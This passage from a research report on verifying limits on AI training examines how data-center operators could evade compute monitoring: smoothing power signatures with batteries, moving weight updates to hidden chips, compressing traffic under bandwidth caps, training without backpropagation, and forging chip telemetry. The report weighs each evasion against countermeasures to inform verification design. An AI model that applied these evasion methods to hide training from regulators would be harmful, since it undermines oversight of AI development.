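A battery can also flatten the load by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute. This doesn't reduce throughput or impair learning, so the operator pays only for equipment, maintenance and some wasted energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, smoothing the 35-megawatt cluster described earlier would cost about $12 million, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion that 50,000 H100s would cost.

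Their design weakens the rhythm without erasing it. By its formula, a swing that repeats once a second becomes about 63 times smaller, so the cluster's 28-megawatt swing would shrink to roughly 450 kilowatts. Other fluctuations at that frequency would shrink by about as much, so a sensitive meter might still detect the rhythm. A bigger energy store could flatten the load further, and Kimpson and colleagues accept that a large enough one would leave no trace of the rhythm in the readings of a meter on the grid side.

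Researchers disagree about how practical it is to smooth training's power draw with batteries at full scale. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls controlling large batteries for high-performance smoothing an open problem. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that repeated charging can wear batteries out, and that data centers also need them for backup power. Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about wear, estimating that their battery would last about 10 to 60 years because each cycle uses less than 1% of its capacity. Supercapacitors tolerate even more frequent charging but store little energy, so *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends them for swings shorter than a second.

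Kimpson and colleagues propose putting a meter between the energy store and the chips, where the power still rises and falls with the training. The verifier could also meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training to smooth the power draw. Both options keep the meters outside the chips, but they are less convenient if the store sits inside the racks, as it would in some newer designs. Meta's cluster has 36 AI chips to a rack, so the verifier would need about 2,300 meters there, one per rack.

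## Can the weight updates be moved to chips that nobody monitors?

The telemetry and power readings described so far come from AI chips or from the cables that power them. An operator might avoid both by giving the monitored chips only work that resembles inference and computing the weight updates on other chips. These could be the ordinary processors (CPUs) beside the AI chips in every server, or AI chips in a building that the verifier doesn't know about. The operator then has to keep data flowing between the two sets of chips.

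### Which part of a training step is cheap to move?

Many developers already move part of each training step off their AI chips because the chips run out of memory. In *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 16 bytes of memory per weight in a typical run. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient takes 2, and the optimizer uses 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Their system keeps the gradients and the optimizer's data in the server's ordinary memory and runs the optimizer step on the CPU. This let a single Nvidia V100 chip train a model with 13 billion weights, about ten times as many as before.

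The CPU can keep up because the optimizer step updates each weight once per batch, however much text the batch contains, while the forward and backward passes repeat their calculations for every token. The table shows the computation in one training step for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, with a batch of 16 million tokens. The last column gives the time this work would take on Nvidia's Grace CPU. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) puts the CPU's speed at 3 trillion FLOP per second, or 1/330 of the speed of the AI chip in the same package.

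| Operation | FLOP per step | Time on one Grace CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1.2 × 10^18 | 4.6 days |
| Backward pass | 2.4 × 10^18 | 9.1 days |
| Optimizer step | About 10^13 | About half a minute |

The optimizer step needs only about 15 operations per weight, which would take the CPU three seconds. The CPU spends the rest of the half-minute reading and rewriting 12 bytes for each weight, or about 16 terabytes of memory traffic in all. The optimizer's data takes up 8 terabytes, so the operator would have to divide it among about six ordinary servers with 1.5 terabytes of memory each. The operator would keep the backward pass on AI chips, since a large cluster of them finishes it in seconds.

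Moving the optimizer step used to slow training considerably. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* that the 2021 method kept an AI chip busy only 63% of the time when training GPT-2, compared with more than 80% without offloading. The chip spent the rest of the time waiting for data. Their system trains up to 1.68 times as fast. Lian and colleagues found that the 2021 method left the AI chip idle 40 to 50% of the time even on newer hardware, where the link between CPU and AI chip carries 900 gigabytes per second instead of 32 or 64. After they redesigned the software for the faster link, training was faster with offloading than without it at every model size they tested.

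The newest systems go further and use the AI chip for calculation while storing almost nothing on it. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 120 billion weights on one Nvidia H200 by keeping the weights and the optimizer's data in 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a closely related system, concludes that ordinary memory now limits the size of model a single server can train.

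Within one server, then, moving the optimizer step may barely reduce throughput. It doesn't affect learning either, because the CPU computes the same update the AI chip would have. But the operator doesn't gain much. Moving the optimizer step might remove the clearest sign of training in Gargiulo and Kulp's power readings, but the backward pass, which is two-thirds of the computing, stays on the monitored chip. At every step, the chip also has to send its gradients to the CPU and receive the updated weights, a total of at least 4 bytes per weight. Two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses measure this traffic.

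### Why the hidden machines need the gradients

If the operator also moved the backward pass to hidden AI chips elsewhere, those chips would need the intermediate results of the forward pass, which are much larger than the text that produced them. In Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one layer's result for one token is 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, while the token itself takes about 2 bytes. The operator could avoid sending these results by having the hidden chips repeat the forward pass from the text, but then the hidden chips would be doing the whole training run without any help from the monitored ones.

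In ordinary pretraining, the monitored chips have to compute the gradients and send them out. In an analysis MIRI published in July 2026, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin calculated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3. At two bytes per weight, the gradients for one step come to 1.342 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds, a group of chips has to send 134 gigabytes per second and receive as much in return. That is almost 100,000 times the traffic of a group of 72 chips answering users' questions, which needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second even if each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second.

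A verifier can exploit this gap by capping the connection's speed. At 1 megabyte per second, sending one set of gradients takes 15.5 days, and returning the updated weights takes another 15.5. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would fill about 925,000 batches of 16 million tokens. Each batch requires one such exchange, so the run would take nearly 80,000 years.

The operator could use bigger batches, which need fewer exchanges, but this doesn't help much. Joshua Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that bigger batches reduce the traffic less than tenfold before training suffers, because a strong model needs at least thousands of successive updates.

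### Designing and testing a cap

Scher and Thiergart calculated how strict such a cap should be for groups of 128 chips. They estimated that a group running the large Llama model needs at most 85 kilobytes per second for inference and 131 gigabytes per second for ordinary training. They assumed that an evader could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second, by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. To slow even this reduced-traffic training about 100-fold, they suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction.

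They also checked whether an operator could give each group a few of the model's layers, so that the groups exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Under their cap, a model designed for this purpose could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the results a hundredfold, whereas Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap on traffic between two servers, using only four Nvidia A100 chips. Ordinary training of two small models sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, with bursts of 700 kilobytes per second against a proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

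They then trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The run was still easy to see, because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes per second.

The test didn't include compression, so it shows little about an evader who uses both methods. If the operator compressed its updates as heavily as Covenant-72B's developers did, each update for this model would be about 0.2 gigabytes, and the test's alarm for total traffic allowed 2 gigabytes an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they note that production clusters may behave differently.

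They also call their own version "trivially spoofable", because it runs the operator's software on the operator's hardware, so the operator could underreport traffic. The engineering firm Amodo has prototyped a limiter that runs on separate network processors. Scher and Thiergart proposed a physical switch between a slow and a fast connection, which inspectors and security cameras could watch. They also suggested metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. They expected such equipment to take less than two years to develop.

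Even an honest operator sometimes needs the fast connection to load a model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading the large Llama model under their bandwidth cap would take about 75 days, so they would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But at 400 gigabits per second, sending the 1.342 terabytes of gradients would take only 27 seconds, so the verifier has to control what passes through during these periods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading each model onto a server that the verifier trusts and checking it there before it goes to the chips. The connection could also be fast only for incoming data, since loading a model doesn't require sending anything out.

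### How much margin does compression leave?

The developers of Covenant-72B compressed their updates to about 0.22 bits per weight. At that rate, an update for a model with 671 billion weights would be about 18 gigabytes. The table compares the traffic with both proposed caps, again assuming 10-second steps. These figures are calculated, and nobody has tested these combinations on a model this large.

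| What each group of chips sends | Average rate | Multiple of a 1-megabyte cap | Multiple of a 125-kilobyte cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 134 GB/s | 134,000 | 1.1 million |
| Compressed gradient at every step | 1.8 GB/s | 1,800 | 15,000 |
| Full update every 500 steps | 268 MB/s | 268 | 2,100 |
| Compressed update every 500 steps | 3.7 MB/s | 3.7 | 29 |

Using both methods together leaves the looser cap with almost no margin. Covenant-72B came even closer to that cap, with each site sending about 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes, an average of 1.7 megabytes per second.

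In the last two rows, however, the weight updates happen inside the monitored group, where telemetry may reveal them. Chips that work alone for 500 steps have to apply 500 optimizer steps to their own copy of the model. An operator that computes every update on unmonitored chips is limited to the first two rows and exceeds even the looser cap by a factor of at least 1,800. The cap and the telemetry therefore work better together than either does alone.

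Rahman's simulator suggests that hardware costs rise sharply once connections are slow enough. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the hardware costs $31 million if each site has a connection of 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10. At 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second, which is close to the looser cap, the operator would need 3,082 sites, compared with 34 at 100 megabits. A cap is much easier to enforce inside a data center that inspectors already visit than on the ordinary internet connections that Rahman considers.

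A stricter cap leaves more margin but may interfere with inference. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second is less than a tenth of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 72 chips need to run DeepSeek-R1 at full speed. Clymer estimates from Google's published token counts that an average rack needs only about 20 kilobytes per second, so the strict cap might suit typical use but slow down the busiest racks. Compressing the text would help, since Scher and Thiergart think it could shrink a token from 17 bits to less than one.

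Fine-tuning an existing model is harder to stop because methods such as LoRA produce updates far smaller than a full gradient. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cap may not prevent such fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning with a small hidden share

In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into generating answers, which is inference. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that if weight updates became a small part of training, limits on connections might not slow training much.

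In Clymer's scenario, the monitored chips generate the answers, and secret data centers with about 5% of the operator's computing power calculate the weight updates. Clymer thinks a state could hide that much. Intelligence agencies have historically estimated secret weapons stocks with a median error of about 15%, although chips are probably easier to count.

Can 5% be enough? Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes 6. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 20% in inference. If the operator trains on a fraction f of the answers it generates, the updates then take up this share of all chip-time:

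share = 15f / (15f + 10)

An operator that trains on every answer needs 60% of its chip-time for updates, far too much to hide. To reduce the share to 5%, it can train on only about 3.5% of the answers. Clymer cites research suggesting that this might work, because most answers teach the model very little, but also cites an experiment in which results began to worsen once the developers kept only one answer in 16, or about 6%. A 5% share therefore seems possible, but the model would probably learn somewhat less well. The 5% share would be easier to reach if inference used the chips less efficiently than in this example.

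The hidden part would still be substantial. For an operator with 10,000 monitored H100s, a 5% hidden share would be about 530 chips. At the prices Rahman uses, they would cost about $27 million, including servers and networking. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take less than six days to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

### Getting weights in and answers out

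The operator also has to send each new version of the model to the monitored chips, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Sending the 1.342 terabytes of a model with 671 billion weights would take 15.5 days at 1 megabyte per second, and 155 days at the 100 kilobytes per second that Clymer assumes. Clymer's scenario uses a 100-gigabyte model made of 32 independent parts, with one part on each server. Each part is about 3 gigabytes and takes eight hours to send. Developers normally update the model every few minutes, so updating it every eight hours is roughly 100 times slower. Clymer expects the delay to be tolerable, partly because models now take longer to generate each answer.

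The operator also has to get the answers off the monitored chips. If the verifier reruns a sample of those chips' work, the secret model's answers won't match the declared model's. Clymer assumes that the verifier has to excuse mismatches in about 1% of the output, so the operator could send out the best 1% of its answers disguised as errors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide 0.1 bits of data in each token, which is a similar share, about 0.6% of a 17-bit token. But keeping only one answer in 100 would probably worsen the results, since in the experiment they began to worsen at one in 16.

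Clymer based the scenario on about a week of research and hasn't tested it. It requires several methods to work together, each of which developers have tried only separately or under easier conditions. Clymer also names three countermeasures, any one of which would probably defeat it with today's training methods:

- Showing that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the monitored chips' computing or memory. The operator could then generate few extra answers on them.
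- Erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, before a new version of the model has finished arriving.
- Reducing the unexplained part of the output from 1% to below 0.01%, which would leave the operator with one answer in 10,000.

At the time of writing, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, but later added that the first and third were probably workable. Cankaya found that inference can be repeated bit for bit, which supports the third. The second looks impractical as stated, since samdorey estimated that filling the memory of a single tray of chips takes 43 minutes. Wiping the memory only once every eight hours would still interrupt an eight-hour upload and would take up about 9% of an honest operator's time, but the verifier would also have to stop the operator from saving the partial upload on a drive.

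One reader of Clymer's post suggested a simpler rule that would allow monitored chips to hold only models the verifier already knows. Each secret update would then break the rule as soon as it reached a monitored chip. Clymer agreed that the measure was valid but had left it out because it requires trusted software on the operator's machines.

### Finding the hidden machines

The verifier can also look for the chips that compute the updates. To stay within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s per site, the operator would have to spread 530 hidden chips over at least 34 sites. These sites would have to exchange updates, which would reduce efficiency by the amount Rahman calculates.

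Rahman's proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per site may be less effective here than it seems. Rahman estimates it would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. That assumes the model has to fit in the fast memory attached to AI chips, the only memory the limit counts. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion weights on a single AI chip by keeping the weights in ordinary memory. Extending the limit to ordinary memory would cover many servers that have nothing to do with AI.

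A chip registry doesn't have this weakness, because the updates still need fast chips for the backward pass. Even an imperfect registry would help. If the operator could hide only 1% of its computing power instead of 5%, then by the formula above it would have to discard more than 99% of its answers. Otherwise, it would have to generate fewer answers and train more slowly.

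## Would training without backpropagation go unrecognised?

The backward pass is the part of training an operator has most reason to move to hidden chips, but the operator could also train without it. Some methods change a model's weights using only forward passes, which are all that inference needs, so monitored chips could do all of the training. In Clymer's reinforcement-learning scenario, for example, the operator would no longer need secret data centers to calculate the weight updates.

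Training methods that avoid backpropagation can remove three of its traces: the intermediate results that fill memory, the heavier second phase of each step, and the exchange of full gradients. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that ordinary fine-tuning used up to 12 times as much memory as inference. Bandwidth caps rely on the gradient traffic, and workload classifiers rely on the other two traces. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for instance, measures how much a chip's memory use grows in the first 30 seconds of a job.

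### Estimating a gradient from two forward passes

The simplest alternative is to try a random change and see whether it helps. The program nudges all the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the model's error on a batch of text. It then nudges them the opposite way and measures again. The difference gives an estimate of the gradient:

g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] z / 2ε

Here w is the list of weights, L is the error, z is a list of random numbers (one per weight), and ε is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Methods like this are called zeroth-order because they calculate the error but not its derivatives.

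Everything in the formula except z is a single number, the slope of the error in the direction z. The true gradient of a model with d weights has d entries, and one number can't determine them all. Over many random directions the estimates average out to the true gradient, but a single estimate is nearly all noise. On average, the square of the slope equals the squared length of the true gradient. The formula then multiplies the slope by z, whose own squared length is about d. So the estimate's squared length is about d times that of the true gradient, and only one part in d of it is useful. If the program averages n directions, Malladi and colleagues show that the factor becomes

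(d + n − 1) / n

For a model with 14 billion weights, averaging over a million directions still leaves a noise factor of about 14,000. To keep this noise from disrupting training, the operator has to take much smaller steps or try more directions, and each extra direction requires two more forward passes. In the worst case, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Malladi and colleagues developed a zeroth-order method called MeZO and used it to fine-tune OPT-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used with backpropagation. Each MeZO step takes 4 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, so with batches of equal size, MeZO would need about 21 times the computation. That is a large increase, but far below the worst case of 13 billion times.

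Their explanation is that a pretrained model needs to change in only a few directions to learn a related task, and that the slowdown depends on the number of these directions instead of on d. They cite research suggesting that fine-tuning can work in fewer than 200 dimensions. They assume that the model has already learned most of what it needs, so their argument doesn't cover training from random weights.

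MeZO needs no more memory than inference, because it regenerates its random numbers from a seed instead of storing them. On one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, it could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with only 2.7 billion for backpropagation. This saving can offset much of the effect of MeZO's slower learning. For the 30-billion-weight model, MeZO needed only half as many chip-hours as backpropagation, which had to spread the work over eight times as many chips. Malladi and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the software, and their comparison left out some common ways of saving memory in backpropagation.

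*FZOO* (2025) reports that zeroth-order training of RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, often takes about 20 times as long to converge as training with Adam, the usual optimizer. Newer versions are faster. The paper's own method was 3% more accurate than MeZO with a third as many forward passes.

### Sharing scores instead of gradients

Evolution strategies try many random changes at once. The program makes a population of N slightly different versions of the model, gives each a score s, and moves the weights toward the versions that did best:

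w_new = w + (α / N) × Σ s_i z_i

The number α sets how far the weights move. Each group of chips tests some of the versions and has to send the other groups only the scores. It doesn't have to send the random changes z_i, because any group that has the seed can generate the same numbers. Every group can then calculate the same new weights for itself.

The traffic therefore depends on the size of the population, not the model. At four bytes per score, a population of 30 needs 120 bytes per update, and one of about a million needs 4.2 megabytes. The full gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is 1.3 terabytes. Even under the strict cap of 125 kilobytes per second, a million scores would take about half a minute to send. Malladi and colleagues point out that the seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers, less than 0.1 megabytes in total, are enough to reconstruct MeZO's whole fine-tuning of a model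 with 66 billion weights. A bandwidth cap that stops ordinary training therefore barely hinders these methods, as long as each group has enough memory to hold the model.

Large populations used to be very slow on AI chips, because each version needed its own full set of altered weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called EGGROLL that builds each random change from two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this replaces 16.8 million random numbers with as few as 8,192. All the versions share the main calculation and differ only in a correction that takes little compute. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) attributes the method's ability to handle billions of weights partly to generating the random numbers on demand, so they never fill the memory.

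EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. It does nearly the same arithmetic as a legitimate service in which many customers share one model, each with a small LoRA modification, so the two could be hard to tell apart.

The shortcut adds very little noise, but it doesn't remove the existing noise. In the formula from *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance for an m-by-n matrix is proportional to mn + 1 with full random changes, and using the thinnest matrices adds 2(m + n + 1) to that factor. For the matrix above, the factor is 16.8 million and the shortcut raises it by 0.1%.

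### Other ways to avoid the backward pass

Forward gradients measure the slope along z exactly, in a single forward pass that also tracks how each result would change. Malladi and colleagues estimate that this takes slightly more than twice the memory of inference, and say that earlier experiments had limited success. The slope still covers only one random direction, so the gradient estimate is still noisy.

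The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. Each layer calculates a gradient for its own weights, and no error travels back through the network. Direct feedback alignment sends the error from the output straight to every layer through fixed random connections. Researchers have tried both methods mostly on networks far smaller than today's language models. Both produce a separate update for every weight, so copies of a model would still have to exchange about as much data as in ordinary training.

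| Method | Backward phase | Intermediate results kept in memory | Data exchanged between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Yes | All layers | Full gradient |
| Zeroth-order methods | No | No | One number per direction |
| Evolution strategies | No | No | One score per version |
| Forward gradients | No, but a heavier forward pass | One layer at a time | One number per direction |
| Forward-forward | Only within each layer | One layer at a time | Full gradient |
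| Direct feedback alignment | Shorter | All layers | Full gradient |

An operator trying to pass as an inference service would therefore gain most from zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies.

### Good results in fine-tuning, almost none in pretraining

On OPT-13B, MeZO came within 1% of backpropagation or beat it on seven of 11 language tasks. On the worst of the other four, MeZO scored 69.6 and backpropagation 83.9. MeZO did less well with very little data. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports that, when RoBERTa-large had only 16 training examples per class, MeZO averaged 64.8 over six tasks and backpropagation averaged 73.0.

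Evolution strategies have done better in reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of seven models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, which involves reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model, even though the team had tuned those methods separately for each model.

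| Test | Without backpropagation | With backpropagation | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: Countdown, 7 billion weights | 66.8% correct | 55.1% | No direct comparison |
| Qiu and colleagues: Countdown, 8 billion weights | 61.2% correct | 51.3% | No direct comparison |
| Sarkar and colleagues: Countdown, 1.5 billion weights | 35% correct | 23% | Same chip and time |
| Sarkar and colleagues: pretraining a tiny model | 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.58 | About 180 times the chip-hours |

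Reinforcement learning suits these methods because it often gives a model only one score for a whole answer. Backpropagation then has little detailed information to pass back through the layers, so the operator loses less by giving it up. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 32 chips for 12 hours, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%.

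These runs are well within even the strictest proposed limit. The largest fine-tuning run that Sarkar and colleagues describe used 128 chips for at most a day. At the peak speed of an H100, that would be about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or a ninth of the draft treaty's cap on further training of an existing model.

Pretraining is different because the model starts with random weights and has to learn from every token. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model with six layers, each 256 units wide, from scratch. A standard transformer of those dimensions has about 5 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion on each token. The run with the largest population, about a million, beat a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but took around 180 times the chip-hours. A population of two, roughly what MeZO uses, did much worse than larger ones.

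The 180-fold figure is a poor guide to how much computing a large run would need. The evolved model beat the baseline, so matching the baseline should have taken less computing. But the baseline used a plain optimizer that usually trains transformers worse than Adam, and the noise is a reason to expect a bigger penalty for bigger models. If the penalty stayed at 180-fold, an operator would need 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to get the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run. That would exceed California's threshold and keep the cluster of 10,000 H100s busy for about 17 months. These experiments are not evidence that an operator could secretly pretrain a frontier model this way today, though secret fine-tuning is much more plausible.

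### What evidence remains

Training without backpropagation still changes the weights, which a verifier can look for by re-executing declared inference. Every version in the population differs from the declared model, so its results should fail to match. Some changes may be too small to alter the words in an answer, so the verifier would also have to compare the underlying numbers. Cankaya's finding that inference can be repeated bit for bit makes this comparison realistic. An operator could declare the versions as customers' LoRA modifications, but it would then have to commit to a new set of them and a new base model at every update.

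An operator that declares none of this work has to explain the missing chip-hours. Monfared and colleagues propose timing and memory measurements that could help, since they indicate whether a chip is busy even if the verifier trusts neither the chip's firmware nor its host computer. The measurements would only need to show that a supposedly idle chip was active, not that it was training.

If training without backpropagation takes much more compute, more compute goes unaccounted for, but not always enough to reveal the training. Suppose a fine-tuning run takes 10^22 FLOP with backpropagation and 21 times as much without it. The cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish the run without backpropagation in about 15 hours, or 0.7% of its time over 90 days. Compute accounting would need an error below 1% to detect it.

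Compact updates also weaken the proposal to check that work divides into small pieces, each reproducible from a fixed model and a little input. MeZO's entire history of 20,000 steps takes up about 40 kilobytes, and the weights at any step can be reproduced from that history and the original model. Fine-tuning of this kind might therefore stay within an input limit of 2 megabytes. Pretraining would exceed that limit. With a million scores per update and the 925,000 updates in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, the history would grow to 3.9 terabytes.

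Some physical traces may remain too. In a synchronized run, all the chips have to finish testing their versions before any can start the next update, so power draw could still rise and fall together across the cluster. MeZO also changes all the weights four times in each step, which inference never does. These changes might leave a trace like that of the optimizer step, which revealed training in Gargiulo and Kulp's power readings.

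### No detection rate yet

The detector studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson don't describe any tests on training without a backward pass, so they give no detection rate for it. Rahman and Tajdari included nine set-ups that they call forward-only execution, but these didn't update any weights, and they used them as examples of work that isn't training.

Rahman and Tajdari's argument from energy doesn't apply to MeZO and evolution strategies, because these methods change the weights without the backward pass it depends on. They may use far more energy in total, but they spread it over many more forward passes, each of which can look like inference.

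The closest evidence concerns prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads a whole prompt at once. A zeroth-order method reads its training text in much the same way. Kimpson ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on honest prefill. The version trained on examples of disguised training classified all of the prefill as training, while the version trained without them classified only 2.4% that way. The first version might catch forward-only training but would also flag honest inference services, while the second would probably miss much of the forward-only training.

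Kimpson's own detector may have a better chance of recognising such training, because it checks only whether a chip's activity resembles the declared work. It flagged all the prefill when the reference recordings left prefill out. But an ordinary chatbot service would have to declare prefill, and the forward passes of hidden training might then be mistaken for it. The detector also flagged every reading from training runs that calculated weight updates but discarded them. An alarm therefore can't establish that a model's weights changed, and the verifier would still have to re-execute the declared work to find out.

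## What if the chip's own firmware and sensors cannot be trusted?

Detectors that read a chip's counters work only if the readings are accurate. Each reading passes through firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip's basic functions, and usually through the operator's software before it reaches the verifier. Modern AI chips have security features that restrict or identify this code, but chip designers built those features for other purposes.

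### What a signature proves

A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that some devices also have rollback protection, which stops the operator from returning to an older version with known flaws. Neither feature shows that the signed firmware works properly or that it measures anything a verifier needs.

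A chip signs its messages with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, prefer chips that generate both keys themselves, so that no outside copy of the private key exists. A valid signature then shows which chip produced a message and that nobody has changed it since.

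In attestation, the chip records which firmware and software it loaded, signs the record, and sends it to the verifier, who compares it with an approved list. This proves which software the chip started, but not that the software received true readings. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a security module's output is only as trustworthy as its input, even if the module works correctly. For example, if a chip does 100 units of work but something between the counter and the signing module changes the figure to 60, the module signs 60 and the signature is valid.

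Attestation also can't account for unrecorded work. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer can run other software that keeps no records. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot to ensure that the chip can run only system software that logs every job. That software would still have to recognize model weights and training data that the operator had disguised, which is an unsolved problem.

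### What current chips lack

A reading is good evidence only if it travels from the counter to the signing module along a path that the operator's software cannot reach. The chip must also sign each reading together with the time and a serial number, so that the verifier notices missing or repeated readings. The program that collects the readings must be an attested monitor, which means that the verifier has examined it and the chip can prove it is running.

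Nvidia signs the H100's firmware, and the chip has built-in counters. But according to Monfared and colleagues, the H100 has no sealed log, and whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Ansari found in April 2026 that no working prototype of on-chip compute metering existed. The added hardware would take up little of the chip. One design that Ansari describes would use 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

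The closest existing product is Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated space where a program can run without the rest of the computer reading or changing it. In April 2025 it was an early release that worked only within a single server, so it couldn't cover a large training run. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such environments to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model.

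Cloud companies offer these environments so that customers don't have to trust the companies with their data. A verifier, by contrast, suspects the party that holds the machine. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing environments lack the physical security to handle an untrusted operator, and Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its product is meant to withstand.

Experts also disagree about where a monitor should run. Nvidia's chips contain a small management processor with access to everything on the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider such processors especially promising because they can monitor the chip's work directly and are hard to tamper with. Baker and colleagues would prefer a separate area of the chip dedicated to security, since a processor that also handles many other tasks is harder to secure.

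O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for having the monitor count clock cycles, which are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. A signed cycle count would help with compute accounting, but it would show only how long a chip ran. Letting the monitor read the chip's memory as well would reveal much more, including the operator's secrets, and would increase the attack surface.

### The operator owns the building

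Researchers with physical access to commercial trusted hardware have repeatedly broken it, and a data-center operator has continuous physical access to the chips in its own building for years.

O'Gara and colleagues hope that the short working life of AI chips, about three years, will limit the damage from flaws, because each new generation can fix those of the last. That helps with the largest training runs, but about 300 old H100s can still do 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s (by one estimate, slightly more than the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023) would cost $120 billion.

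How much this matters depends on who the operator is. Petrie and Aarne think attested software may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. But they doubt it would hold against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access.

Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with a chip, but it doesn't prevent the interference. Inspectors need to check only a small random sample. If an operator has tampered with 300 of its 10,000 chips and left visible marks, inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

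Tamper-responsive hardware erases its keys or permanently disables the chip when it detects interference. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to check what a chip has done, but that a promise about future use needs a tamper response, because an operator that no longer minds being caught could otherwise break the seal and carry on. The response has to be very reliable. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten chips a year, worth $300,000 in total, and some training runs would stop.

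Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate what it would cost per chip. At $1,000 a chip, defeating the enclosures on 300 chips would cost an operator $300,000, which is too little to deter anyone. At $100,000 a chip, it would cost $30 million, more than three times the price of the chips.

### Making the chip trustworthy

Some designers want to fix the chip or put something trustworthy right beside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, sets out the most developed plan, which is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs.

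Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the chips' work, checks it against an agreed rule, and issues a signed certificate that the work complied. The operator's code and data never leave the enclosure. The design is "flexible" because the rule can change, but only if parties named in advance approve the update.

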